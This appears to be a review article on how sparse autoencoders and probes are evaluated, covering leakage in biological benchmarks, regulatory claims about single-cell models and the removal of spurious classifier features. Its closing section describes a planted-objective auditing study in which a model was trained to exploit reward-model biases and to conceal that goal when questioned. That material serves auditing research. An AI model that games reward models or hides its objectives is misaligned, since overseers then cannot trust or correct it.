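- Grouping sequences by similarity keeps close relatives on the same side. *SpanSeq* (2024) does this for genes, proteins and whole genomes. For DNA, hashFrag searches for similar pairs and sets its threshold by checking how well shuffled sequences align by chance.
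- Grouping proteins by evolutionary or structural class catches more distant relatives. *Deep learning extends de novo protein modelling coverage of genomes* (2018) recommends this because many related proteins share less than 20% of their sequence.

These methods don't always work as intended. *Refnd* (2026), which introduces a competing tool, found that the popular clustering program MMseqs2 put some pairs of peptides in separate groups even though their similarity exceeded the chosen limit. Adams and colleagues used the same program for their 30% limit, so some closer relatives may have remained in their test. Processing the data after the split can also undo it. In *SCL2205*, a dataset for predicting where proteins are located in a cell, adding relatives of only a tenth of the training proteins to the training set brought back at least 5.2% leakage.

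The right split also depends on the task. *mRNABench* compared three alternatives to random splitting on RNA, and none lowered scores on every task. Separating sequences by shared short strings had more effect on predicting where proteins bind RNA, which depends on motifs of four to seven letters, while separating related genes had more effect on predicting what a gene does.

A pretrained model may have already seen the test sequences during pretraining, so a clean split of the test data doesn't solve the problem. *Evaluating out of distribution generalization of protein language models* measured the effect by pretraining models that differed only in how much their data overlapped with the test set. More overlap made the models substantially better at finding protein domains in the test set but hardly changed validation perplexity, so ordinary measures of pretraining would not have revealed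 the leak.

The same problem affects tests of SAE features. Researchers can choose a feature on one set of proteins or genomes and score it on another, but the underlying model may have trained on both. A fair test requires sequences with no detectable relatives in the pretraining data. The model's developers could set such sequences aside before training. Other researchers would have to look for newly sequenced organisms from lineages that are almost absent from public databases.

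## Single-cell models: many labelled features, little gene regulation

Models of gene activity have a version of the relatedness problem. Genes that take part in the same process tend to be active in the same cells, so a model can often predict one gene's activity from another's without having learned which gene controls the other. *Single-cell models* learn from counts of each gene's RNA copies in individual cells. Two widely used ones, Geneformer and scGPT, were trained on about 30 million and 33 million cells, respectively.

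Both models treat each gene as a token. According to *Single-Cell Whole-Transcriptome Detection Expands the Observable RNA Space for AI Virtual-Cell Models*, Geneformer sorts a cell's genes by activity, adjusted for how abundant each gene usually is, and learns to predict hidden genes in the list. scGPT receives a value for each gene's activity along with the gene's token, and learns to predict hidden values.

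Suppose a transcription factor, A, switches on genes B and C. The expression of all three rises and falls together (*co-expression*), but only A *regulates* the others. Silencing A lowers B and C, but silencing B leaves A and C unchanged. In undisturbed cells, B and C can look as closely linked as A and B, so a feature that activates on all three genes may reflect only co-expression.

### Two atlases of features

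In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained a TopK SAE on every layer of both models, with 32 features active at a time.

| | Geneformer | scGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 18 | 12 |
| Features per layer | 4,608 | 2,048 |
| Features that fired on test data | 82,525 | 24,527 |
| Features with a database annotation | 43,241 (52.4%) | 7,595 (31.0%) |
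| Cells used to train the SAEs | 2,000 from the leukaemia cell line K562 | 3,000 from immune tissue, kidney and lung |

The totals mostly reflect dictionary size. The eighteen SAEs have 4,608 features each, or 82,944 in total, and all but 419 fired. Kendiukhov describes Geneformer as representing at least 82,525 biological concepts in 1,152 dimensions, but each layer has its own 1,152 dimensions and its own SAE. Larger dictionaries would probably have given the same model a higher count.

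To label a feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes with the highest average activation and checked whether they overlapped with gene lists from five databases more than expected by chance. One feature's top genes included CDK1 and CDC20, which help cells divide, so it was labelled as a cell-division feature. Genes in the same pathway are often expressed together, so a feature can get this kind of label without representing any gene regulation. Fewer than 1% of the matches in Geneformer were with lists of a single transcription factor's targets.

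A label can also describe something that isn't happening in the cells. One feature in the K562 atlas is labelled "B cell activation", but K562 cells are not B cells. The label may correctly describe what the feature's top genes do in other cells.

Raw activations can also receive many labels. *Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model* found significant annotations for about 64% of SAE features in another model, AIDO.Cell, and for about 34% of the raw activations. Kendiukhov did not test an untrained model as a control, but in Geneformer the annotation rate was highest in the first layer, at 58.6%, which suggests that many of the labels require little processing by the model.

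### Silencing 48 transcription factors

To test for regulation, Kendiukhov used data from an experiment that silenced genes in K562 cells with CRISPR interference, which blocks a cell from reading a chosen gene. The test covered 100 silenced genes, including 48 transcription factors with known targets in TRRUST, a curated database. It had three steps:

1. Pass 20 cells with the silenced gene through Geneformer, and use the SAE for layer 11 to obtain feature activations.
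2. Compare each feature's activations with those at 100,000 gene positions in control cells. A feature *responds* if the difference is statistically significant and its size exceeds 0.5.
3. For a transcription factor, check whether the top genes of the responding features include more of its TRRUST targets than chance would predict. If so, the factor has a *specific response*.

Silencing a gene changed at least one feature in 92 of the 100 cases, with an average of 2.54 responding features. But only three of the 48 transcription factors (6.2%) had a specific response, below the 30% Kendiukhov had set as the criterion for success.

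With so few factors, the percentage is uncertain. A 95% Wilson confidence interval, which works reasonably well for small proportions, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat p = 3/48$, $n = 48$ and $z = 1.96$. This gives a range of 2.1% to 16.8%, well below the 30% criterion. The interval covers only the luck of which factors were in the sample. It doesn't cover errors in the database or in the test.

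Kendiukhov then asked whether the SAE had performed poorly because it was trained only on K562 cells. New SAEs, trained on an equal mix of K562 and other tissues, gave specific responses for five factors at layer 11 (10.4%, with a confidence interval of 4.5% to 22.2%) and for zero, four and one at three other layers. None of the three factors with specific responses in the original SAE was among the five at layer 11. With five factors gained and three lost, the difference is well within what chance would produce.

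Kendiukhov concludes that the limitation is in Geneformer, not the SAE. The second experiment doesn't establish this, because it kept the same SAE design, silenced cells, target database and scoring method. Any of these could have hidden regulatory information that the model does contain.

### The rate expected by chance

The paper does not state the significance threshold for the last step. If it was the usual 5%, and each responding feature had its own test, chance alone could account for all three successes. With the average of 2.54 responding features per factor, the probability of at least one false match is

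$$1 - 0.95^{2.54} \approx 0.12$$

or about six of the 48 factors. Correcting for multiple tests would lower this number, and so would the short gene lists, which often make the test stricter than its nominal threshold. Swapping the target lists among factors and repeating the test would measure the chance rate directly.

A specific response can also rest on very little evidence. For example, if a factor has 10 known targets among 10,000 possible genes, a random list of 20 genes has about a 2% chance of containing one of them, so a single shared gene could be enough to pass at the 5% significance level.

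The 92% detection rate needs a similar control. Kendiukhov does not report how often 20 ordinary control cells would produce a "response" when compared with the other controls, so it is unclear what share of silenced genes Geneformer really detects.

### How the test could miss real regulation

Other weaknesses could make the result too low. TRRUST contains only a fraction of the targets of human transcription factors, and it combines evidence from many kinds of cell, so a target that matters in the liver may be inactive in K562. A feature could therefore represent a factor's real targets in K562 and still fail the test.

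The comparison with control cells also detects broad changes more easily than narrow ones. A K562 cell in this dataset has about 2,000 active genes, so if silencing a factor affects only 20 targets, about 1% of the gene positions change. If the test pooled all positions, as the description suggests, a feature confined to those targets might not shift enough to count as a response. Comparing the feature's activation at each gene with its activation at the same gene in control cells would be more sensitive.

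Using only the top 20 genes also loses information. A transcription factor may regulate hundreds of genes, and a feature for its targets could fire on all of them while the best-documented targets fall outside the top 20.

The SAE may also fail to separate regulatory programs that the model represents. *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?* (Schuster, 2024) tested this with simulated gene activity whose causes were known. SAE features closely matched the gene counts and the hidden variables directly behind them, but no single feature represented the variables at the start of the process. The SAE also did not identify the known variables significantly better than older methods such as principal component analysis. A low score on the K562 test could therefore reflect a shortcoming of the SAE, even though retraining it on more tissues made little difference.

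### Why the ablation result does not conflict

Kendiukhov also ablated 50 richly annotated features in layer 11 of Geneformer, one at a time, and measured the effect on the model's output in 200 cells. The specificity of each feature was

$$S = \frac{|\bar\Delta_{\text{target}}|}{|\bar\Delta_{\text{other}}|}$$

where $\bar\Delta_{\text{target}}$ is the average change at genes that match the feature's label, and $\bar\Delta_{\text{other}}$ is the average change at all other genes. Median specificity was 2.36, and 30 of the 50 features had a value above 2. The highest value, 114.5, came from a change of −0.208 at the labelled genes and about +0.002 elsewhere, so the nearly zero denominator accounts for much of its size.

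These features have a causal effect on Geneformer's predictions, but that does not show that they represent causal relationships in the cell. For example, a feature that encodes which genes are active during cell division would help predict other cell-division genes. Deleting it would mainly harm those predictions, whether it represented regulation or co-expression. The silencing experiment instead tests whether the features correspond to the effects of intervening in a real cell.

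Some of the specificity follows from how the test works. A feature's label comes from the genes on which it fires most strongly, and setting the feature to zero changes activations only where it was active, so the output at those genes is likely to change most. A stricter test would compare labelled genes with unlabelled ones on which the feature fires just as strongly.

The ablation result did not hold for scGPT, where median specificity was 0.98 and no feature exceeded 2. Kendiukhov had not saved the original activity values and gave every gene a value of 1.0, which probably weakened the effect. Repeating the experiment with real values would show whether scGPT's features have specific effects.

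### Other searches for regulation

Several later studies help show how much the choice of test matters. *Causal circuit tracing reveals distinct computational architectures in single-cell foundation models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) ablated features and recorded which features in later layers changed. It converted each link between two features into a set of gene pairs, using the 15 genes that most strongly activated each feature. In Geneformer, pairs from TRRUST appeared only 1.12 times as often as expected, while pairs from ENCODE, which records where transcription factors bind DNA, appeared 2.06 times as often. The ENCODE data come from five cell lines, with K562 contributing the most.

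The better match suggests TRRUST may have made the earlier result look worse than it was. However, the ENCODE list contains 37.5% of all possible pairs, and a factor can bind near a gene without changing its activity. Many factors bind near highly active genes, so features that favour such genes might match the list without linking factors to the genes they regulate.

The links also barely predicted the direction of change when a gene was silenced. Guessing does slightly better than 50% here because most predictions and most measured changes are decreases. If 85% of predictions and 55% of measurements are negative, for example, unrelated signs would agree in

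$$0.85 \times 0.55 + 0.15 \times 0.45 = 53.5\%$$

of cases. After correcting for this, Kendiukhov found an advantage of 0.03 percentage points in K562 and 0.35 points in RPE1, a line of retinal cells.

For pairs supported by ENCODE binding data, the advantages rose to 0.89 and 1.03 points. The paper interprets this as a weak signal of direct regulation. But with 3,545 and 5,009 pairs, the standard errors are about 0.8 and 0.7 points even if every pair is independent, so chance could easily explain these advantages.

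The circuit study also measured how much choosing well-labelled features exaggerates the biology in the results. When Kendiukhov started from such features in Geneformer, 52.4% of the annotated links joined features that shared a database term. The share was 21.5% and 26.3% in two samples that started from randomly chosen annotated features. About 8.5% would be expected by chance.

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability*, examined *attention weights*, which determine how much one position draws on another. In a late layer of Geneformer, attention ranked known targets above other genes more often than chance for all nine transcription factors with enough data (average AUROC 0.654). The model therefore does seem to contain some information related to regulation, which qualifies the atlas's conclusion.

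That information did not help predict which genes would change after a silencing experiment. Attention had an AUROC of 0.704, and correlation between genes had 0.703. A much simpler predictor, how variable a gene's activity is, reached 0.881. Combining variability with average activity and how often a gene goes undetected gave 0.895, and adding attention lowered this by 0.0004.

The same tests easily detected regulation that Kendiukhov had planted in simulated data, so they weren't too weak to find it. Variable genes tend to change almost regardless of which factor the experimenter silences, so a score that mostly identifies such genes can be mistaken for one that identifies regulatory targets. In K562, attention's AUROC for TRRUST targets fell from 0.66 to 0.54 after Kendiukhov adjusted for simple properties of each gene.

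### A simulation with a known regulatory network

Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models*, avoided relying on incomplete databases by simulating 128 genes with a fully known regulatory network. They trained scGPT from scratch on the simulated data, then combined it with a second model, STATE, and trained both to predict the effects of changing a gene.

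In the simulation, a matrix $A$ describes how genes influence one another, and a vector $\gamma$ describes the experimenter's change to one gene. The direct effects $d$ and the total effects $t$, after the system settles, are

$$d = A\gamma, \qquad t = -A^{-1}\gamma$$

The second equation holds because gene activity $x$ changes at the rate $Ax + \gamma$ and settles when that rate is zero. If one gene controls a second, and the second controls a third, changing the first affects the second directly and the third indirectly. A silencing experiment measures total effects, which include the indirect ones, while a list of targets describes only direct effects, so even a perfect model of silencing would not reproduce the list exactly.

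The team traced the model's predictions back to its inputs to estimate how much each gene contributed. These estimates matched the direct targets in the network modestly but significantly better than those in 999 randomly rewired versions, in which every gene kept its number of incoming and outgoing links. They did not recover whether each effect was an increase or a decrease.

In a more realistic test, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues assumed that an analyst knew the direct regulatory links only among the six genes that changed most after each intervention. The estimates still clearly outperformed randomly chosen targets and shuffled interventions, but were no longer significantly better than the rewired networks. The method had identified genes that change strongly, but not which of them the altered gene directly controls.

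The same control would be useful for the atlas. A few of the 48 transcription factors may have passed because genes with many known regulators appear often among the features' top genes. Rewiring TRRUST while keeping each gene's number of links would show whether the matches depend on which factor regulates which gene.

### Features that follow the laboratory

Gene-activity data also contain *batch effects*, which are differences caused by the laboratory, equipment or day of an experiment. If most of the kidney cells in a dataset come from one laboratory, a feature that responds to that laboratory's method could easily be labelled "kidney cell".

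*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models* examined scGPT and scFoundation and found features that carried both technical and biological signals. Many features identified cell types across several studies, but they often did not form a single general representation of a type. A feature for T cells in one dataset may therefore be less reliable in another. A later version of the paper added Geneformer and again found both kinds of signal.

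Changing some of these features reduced unwanted technical effects in the models' output while preserving the main biological signal. This is evidence that the models use the technical information, and it suggests a way to correct for those effects. Correction is harder when biological differences line up with batch, because removing a feature that encodes the laboratory could also remove a real difference between the cells studied there.

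Schuster's simulation also included batch effects. A linear model could recover the batch variables from the simulated model's internal representation more accurately than it could recover the original biological programs. This makes sense because a model trained to reproduce measurements benefits from representing anything that changes them, whether the change comes from the cell or the laboratory.

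In Kendiukhov's atlas, 99.0% of the features in one layer of scGPT were enriched in at least one of 56 cell types. Because nearly every feature is enriched, enrichment is weak evidence about what any one feature encodes, and the analysis did not test for batch effects. A simple check would compare a feature's activation on the same cell type from several laboratories, then on different cell types from the same laboratory. If the feature encodes cell type, its activation should stay similar in the first comparison and differ in the second.

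### Similar problems in a DNA model

The feature labels in *Hidden State Genomics*, the study of the Nucleotide Transformer, were also inconsistent across layers and too weak to support causal claims. In Geneformer, the share of features with a label stayed between 45.4% and 58.6% across layers, but only 2–3% of all its features had a close match in the next layer.

The DNA study therefore built graphs linking DNA sequences to the features they activated, then compared sequences that bind the drug cisplatin with sequences that don't. It selected candidate features using PageRank, a measure that gives more weight to features linked to other well-connected parts of the graph.

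Intervening on some candidate features that suppressed a classifier's binding prediction could make its signal collapse, while features associated with binding had a cumulative effect that depended on other binding signals being present. Testing one feature at a time, as in Kendiukhov's ablations, could therefore miss features that matter only in combination.

Like cisplatin binding, transcription factor binding depends on a short stretch of DNA, so a binding site may be a more realistic target for an SAE than a whole regulatory network. Ali looked for such sites by training SAEs on the Nucleotide Transformer and a second model with a different architecture. A feature for a binding site would still not show which gene the factor controls or whether it has any effect in a particular cell.

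## Finding and removing spurious features in text models

A feature that encodes the laboratory is hard to remove from a single-cell model when laboratory and biology vary together. Researchers who work with text can create the same kind of confound on purpose and test ways to correct for it. They usually use Bias in Bios, a dataset of short professional biographies labeled by profession and gender. They train a profession classifier only on male professors and female nurses, so that gender predicts profession perfectly, and then try to make the classifier rely on profession alone.

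### How SHIFT works

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) introduced SHIFT (Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), a method for finding and removing spurious features that a classifier relies on. Most earlier methods need labelled examples in which the intended signal (such as profession) and the spurious one (such as gender) conflict, for example biographies of male nurses. SHIFT instead uses a person's judgement about which features are spurious. The classifier is a *linear probe*, a single layer of weights trained on a language model's activations.

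1. **Find the features that the classifier uses.** The researchers estimate how much the classifier's loss would change if they set each SAE feature $a$ to zero:

$$\mathrm{IE}(a) = m(x \mid a = 0) - m(x), \qquad m(x) = -\ln C(y \mid x)$$

Here $C(y \mid x)$ is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label $y$ for biography $x$. Running the model once per feature would take too long, so they approximate the change from the slope of the loss at ten points between zero and the feature's actual value. They keep the features with the largest effects, 67 for Pythia-70M and 46 for Gemma 2 2B.

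2. **Judge each feature.** A person looks at the text that activates the feature most strongly and at the words it makes the model more likely to predict, then decides whether it is relevant to the task. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features irrelevant. Some of these promoted female-associated language in biographies of women, for example.

3. **Ablate the irrelevant features.**

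4. **Retrain if necessary.** Ablation can damage the classifier, so the researchers can retrain its weights on the same biased biographies, using activations from the ablated model.

### Accuracy before and after

The test set has equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The gender columns show how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so the ideal value is 50%. "Worst group" is the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

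| Method | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 67.7% | 87.4% | 81.9% | 24.4% | 18.2% |
| Random features ablated | 61.8% | 67.3% | 87.5% | 82.3% | 24.4% | 18.0% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% | 54.0% | 51.5% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 95.0% | 52.0% | 52.4% | 89.0% | 92.9% |
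| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 90.2% | 60.1% | 50.1% | 67.7% | 86.7% |
| Neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 65.1% | 73.2% | 84.3% | 41.5% | 5.6% |
| Features chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 80.8% | 54.3% | 53.7% | 62.9% | 56.7% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 95.0% | 49.4% | 50.6% | 91.9% | 93.1% |

Half of the test biographies describe a male nurse or a female professor, and for these an answer can match the profession or the gender but not both. The share of these cases in which the classifier follows gender is therefore

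$$0.5 + (\text{gender accuracy} - \text{profession accuracy})$$

After SHIFT and retraining, this share fell from about 76% to 9% for Pythia and from 64% to 7% for Gemma. Both classifiers ended up about as accurate as ones trained on balanced data, although they never saw a labelled male nurse or female professor.

The neuron baseline had an unfair advantage, because the team used the balanced data to pick the neurons that contributed most to predicting gender. It still did much worse than SHIFT, since those neurons also helped to identify the profession. The concept bottleneck, a stronger baseline, gives the classifier only the similarities between a biography's activations and a set of concept vectors. On Gemma, it beat SHIFT until the team added retraining.

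### Gender in single words

Biographies reveal gender mainly through words such as "she", "his" and "Mr", so an SAE whose features only detect individual words might succeed on Bias in Bios. Heap and colleagues found such features even in networks with random weights, so success on it is weak evidence that an SAE has isolated a concept of gender.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, ablated gender features in different parts of Pythia. Profession accuracy rose from 59% with no ablation to 88% when they used SAEs throughout the model, and was still 86% when they used only the SAE on the token embeddings.

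In a later replication, ablating only the 10 embedding features among the original experiment's 55 gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% in the worst group. Ablating the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%. The critics then dropped the SAE, deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biased biographies, and trained a probe on an early layer of Pythia. The probe reached 93.7% overall and 89.2% in the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. With a different language model, a probe on the embeddings alone reached 92.7%, so the task hardly needs a language model.

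The critics direct this objection at the dataset, not at SHIFT itself. In principle, SHIFT has an advantage over deleting pronouns, because someone reading a list of features might discover that gender is the problem, while deleting pronouns requires already knowing it. This experiment didn't test that advantage, because the researchers who judged the features had also built the bias into the data.

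### Harder tests

Karvonen and colleagues replaced the human judge with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and added a task based on Amazon reviews, in which a product's category is correlated with whether the review is positive. No short list of words covers either property. They scored each SAE by

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

where the three terms are the classifier's accuracy after ablation, its accuracy before ablation, and the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended label. If ablation raises accuracy from 60% to 84% and the oracle reaches 92%, the score is 24/32, or 0.75. SAEs also improved Gemma's classifiers on the reviews, so the method works on more than pronouns.

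*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a standard benchmark and applied it to more than 200 SAEs. It trains a second probe on the unwanted label, such as gender, and ablates the features that contribute most to that probe, so it needs no judge. This makes scoring fast, but the benchmark measures only how well an SAE isolates an artifact that someone has already identified and labelled.

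Most SAE designs did worse on this benchmark as their dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features. The team suspects that larger dictionaries split gender into many narrow features, so ablating 20 of them leaves much of the gender information in place. Larger dictionaries also scored better on interpretability, so features can become easier to describe even as the concept becomes harder to remove. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features together, generally improved with size on Gemma. Developers still use the benchmark to compare new training methods, as in *Aligned Training* (2026).

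The critics of Bias in Bios asked for tests on *reward models*, which score a language model's answers during training and may score flattering or long answers above correct ones. Two later methods work on these models. *SteerRM* (2026) generates pairs of answers that differ in format or style, finds the SAE features that respond to format, and suppresses them while the reward model is scoring. *BiasReducer* (2026) trains chosen dimensions of an SAE-like network to represent attributes such as length, sycophancy and confidence, because sparsity alone doesn't determine which dimension represents what. Reward models are closer to practical use than a classifier of nurses and professors, but both methods still start with attributes that someone already suspects are spurious.

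### A stray phrase in Tulu-3

An SAE can also help find an artifact that nobody has named. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used one to search the fine-tuning data for Tulu-3, a language model based on Llama 3.1 8B. They used an existing SAE for a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, instead of training one on Tulu-3. They passed each text through the larger model and labeled the text with whichever of the SAE's 65,536 features it activated.

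Next, they looked for pairs of features that occurred together unusually often, using normalized pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\ln \dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\ln p(i,j)}$$

Here $p(i)$ is the share of texts with feature $i$, and $p(i,j)$ is the share with both. NPMI is 0 for unrelated features and 1 for features that always occur together. For example, if one feature appears in 2% of prompts, another in 1% of responses, and both in 0.8% of prompt–response pairs, NPMI is about 0.76. Most strong correlations are uninteresting, such as the one between "dog" and "pet", so the team kept only pairs whose labels had dissimilar meanings.

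In a sample of 10,000 training examples, features for mathematics, lists and LaTeX (a system for typesetting formulas) in the prompts were correlated with features for "hope" in the responses. Jiang and colleagues read the examples and found that many answers to math problems contained the sentence "I hope it is correct", which explained the correlation. The dataset's creators had included this sentence in formatting instructions for the model that wrote the answers. Jiang and colleagues could not tell whether the creators had meant Tulu-3 to learn it.

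The team then tested whether Tulu-3 had learned the correlation in its training data. By comparing examples with and without the phrase, they found five properties of prompts that might trigger it, then wrote new prompts that varied these properties. Tulu-3 tended to produce the phrase when a problem had several parts and involved a character. It sometimes did so even for coding questions, where this math convention makes little sense. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has the same base model but different fine-tuning, never produced it.

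This is good evidence that Tulu-3 picked up the habit from its fine-tuning data. Removing the phrase from the data and fine-tuning again would confirm it. The evidence that the SAE was useful is less complete. A language model that read the same data in batches and listed correlations did not find this one. In a test with planted correlations, the SAE method recovered them, while the language model's findings changed when the team shuffled the texts. But an exact sentence that recurs in thousands of answers is easy to find by counting repeated phrases, and the team reports no such baseline. The SAE's more distinctive contribution was to connect the phrase to properties of the prompt.

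### What simpler methods also reveal

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes trained on SAE features with probes trained on ordinary activations, using Gemma 2 9B and 113 text classification datasets. They tested whether adding SAE probes to five ordinary probing methods would help someone who picks the best method for each dataset on validation data. The SAE probe was chosen for 14 datasets, but the average test score fell slightly. SAE probes also did not help on average with scarce data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels.

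Individual SAE features exposed problems in the datasets. One dataset was meant to test whether a probe can distinguish human writing from ChatGPT text. A single feature did so with an AUROC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space, so a probe that reads the last token could score well without detecting anything else about the writing. An ordinary logistic regression probe, run over 2.8 million tokens of other text, also responded most strongly to punctuation.

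Another feature seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences in CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical English. When it fired on a sentence labelled "grammatical", the sentence often looked ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues used three language models to judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority judgement differed from the label in 25% of cases. The dataset's creators had found that native speakers disagreed with 13% of labels, so the language models may have been too strict in some cases. Logistic regression also flagged mislabelled sentences, but the single SAE feature was considerably more accurate on the examples where the majority judgement differed from the label. This may be because a probe with thousands of adjustable weights learns some of the labelling errors, while a single feature is less able to fit them.

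These results show that simple probes contain the same information, but not that a researcher would have noticed it there. The team used SAE features to find both problems and checked the baselines only after they knew what to look for. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs also have practical advantages. Public websites already provide examples for SAE features, and an SAE can separate several signals that an ordinary probe combines into one direction.

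Removing suspicious features helped only a little. On three tasks where SAE probes did badly on altered test data, another model, o1, ranked eight features by relevance. Keeping only the top one raised AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two tasks, while the third seemed to need all eight. Most of the failure came from features that were relevant but too narrow, which a correct judgment of relevance would not have ruled out. For example, a feature for the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 after translation into French, because it didn't fire on the French phrase at all.

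### Which of two correlated features a classifier learns

When an artifact and the intended feature are perfectly correlated, a classifier can fit the training labels using either one. A 2026 experiment measured which one a classifier learns, using 37 properties of text, such as its language, its tone and whether it contains lies. For each pair of properties, the experimenters trained classifiers on passages in which the two always varied together, such as Spanish code for one class and English prose for the other. They then tested these classifiers on Spanish prose and English code, where the two properties imply different classes. They compared probes on the language model Qwen3-1.7B with fine-tuned versions of the whole model.

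Let $\Delta(A,B)$ be the classifier's average log-odds in favour of the answer that property $A$ suggests over the one that $B$ suggests. The experimenters found that they could give each property a single *feature strength* $s$ such that

$$\Delta(A,B) \approx s_A - s_B$$

This works like chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result. Predicting each pair from the others gave the correct winning property for 96.5% of pairs with probes and 92.4% with fine-tuning.

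For probes that average activations over a passage, some algebra explains the pattern. Suppose changing property $A$ moves the average activation by a vector $v_A$, and changing $B$ moves it by $v_B$. Both properties differ between the two training classes, so a simple probe measures along $v_A + v_B$. A test passage with $A$ from the first class and $B$ from the second lies at $(v_A - v_B)/2$ from the midpoint, so its score is

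$$(v_A + v_B)\cdot\frac{v_A - v_B}{2} = \frac{\lVert v_A\rVert^2 - \lVert v_B\rVert^2}{2}$$

The probe therefore relies on whichever property shifts the activations more, even if it isn't the one the experimenter intended. This may partly explain why gender had such a strong influence in Bias in Bios, where "he" or "she" can recur in every sentence.

The language of the passage and leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits, were among the strongest properties. Lying, sycophancy, harmful advice and references to being an AI were among the weakest, and mostly remained so in a model with 27 billion parameters. A lie detector trained on lies that share a writing style could easily learn to detect the style instead of the lying.

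Telling the model which property to use barely changed the probes, though it generally helped with fine-tuning. Adding one of the missing combinations to the training data, labeled by the intended property, corrected the answers on the other in 69% of cases. This fix consistently failed when the artifact was much stronger.

An AI system ran most of these experiments, and nobody reviewed its code in detail. The experimenters think it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but put the chance that the overall account is right at around 80%. They worry most about the passages, which language models wrote and the experimenters only spot-checked. The single rating also fails in some cases. The fine-tuned model learned mood when one class contained confident, happy passages and the other hedged, sad ones, but it learned confidence when the experimenters paired confidence with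 sadness instead.

### Deciding which feature is irrelevant

SHIFT depends on a person to recognise irrelevant features, because nothing in the SAE marks them and the experimenters' purpose determines which features are spurious. In a 2024 study by Karvonen and colleagues, the classifiers for Gemma mostly picked up profession, whereas those of Marks and colleagues had mostly picked up gender. Karvonen and colleagues report that settings such as batch size changed the balance. They therefore ran the test in reverse, treating profession as the unwanted signal. The method worked in this direction too, and ablating profession features raised accuracy on gender from 64% to 83% for professors and nurses.

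A misleading label can cause the wrong decision even when the purpose is clear. In one of the datasets used by Kantamneni and colleagues, a feature identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic label described it as the names of researchers and scientific authors. Anyone who trusted the label would have removed the most useful feature. Human and model judgments can also differ. After Karvonen and colleagues refined their instructions to Claude on 60 hand-labelled examples, Claude agreed only moderately with the human labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

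People can judge biographies this way because they know what a nurse does and can read the text. This is much harder with DNA. The Oxford team could recognise the CMV enhancer as out of place only because they had a label for it and knew that viruses should be absent. It may also be hard in audits for hidden goals, where the auditor doesn't know the goal in advance.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) relies partly on a language model's judgement to find spurious features and doesn't use SAEs. The model reads unlabelled examples and proposes recurring surface patterns that aren't logically necessary for the task, writing each as a rule that a computer can check. The method keeps rules that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. Another language model then edits examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer, and the researchers measure whether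 the classifier's prediction changes.

They applied this to MNLI, in which a classifier decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The odds of a "contradiction" label are 2.86 times as high when "never" appears, but that doesn't show that a classifier uses the word. Of ten patterns that passed the statistical tests, the edits confirmed nine for the language model BERT and six for RoBERTa, which did not use the contradiction cues that BERT relied on. Both models had the same training data, so examining the data alone could not have shown which one had learned the artifact. On a sentiment task, the edits confirmed none of the patterns, and retraining the classifier to ignore them did not help.

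## What audits of language models can conclude from features

An auditor looking for a hidden goal usually has no suspected pattern to test with edits like UNMASK's. SAEs are attractive here because they supply thousands of candidates. To test whether SAEs help, researchers have planted goals in language models and asked auditors to find them.

### An audit of a planted objective

The best-known test is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 Anthropic study in which four teams investigated a model without knowing what its makers had trained it to do. The planted objective was to exploit flaws in reward models. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe the method and repeat it with Llama 3.3 70B. It has three stages:

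1. Train the model on synthetic documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for answers that recommend films or give numbers with needless decimals.
2. Train it to exploit most of these biases in conversation. The researchers held five back, so the model knew about them only from the documents.
3. Train it to hide the objective when questioned.

The replicated model exploited the five held-out biases too, so the documents influenced its behaviour beyond the cases it had practised.

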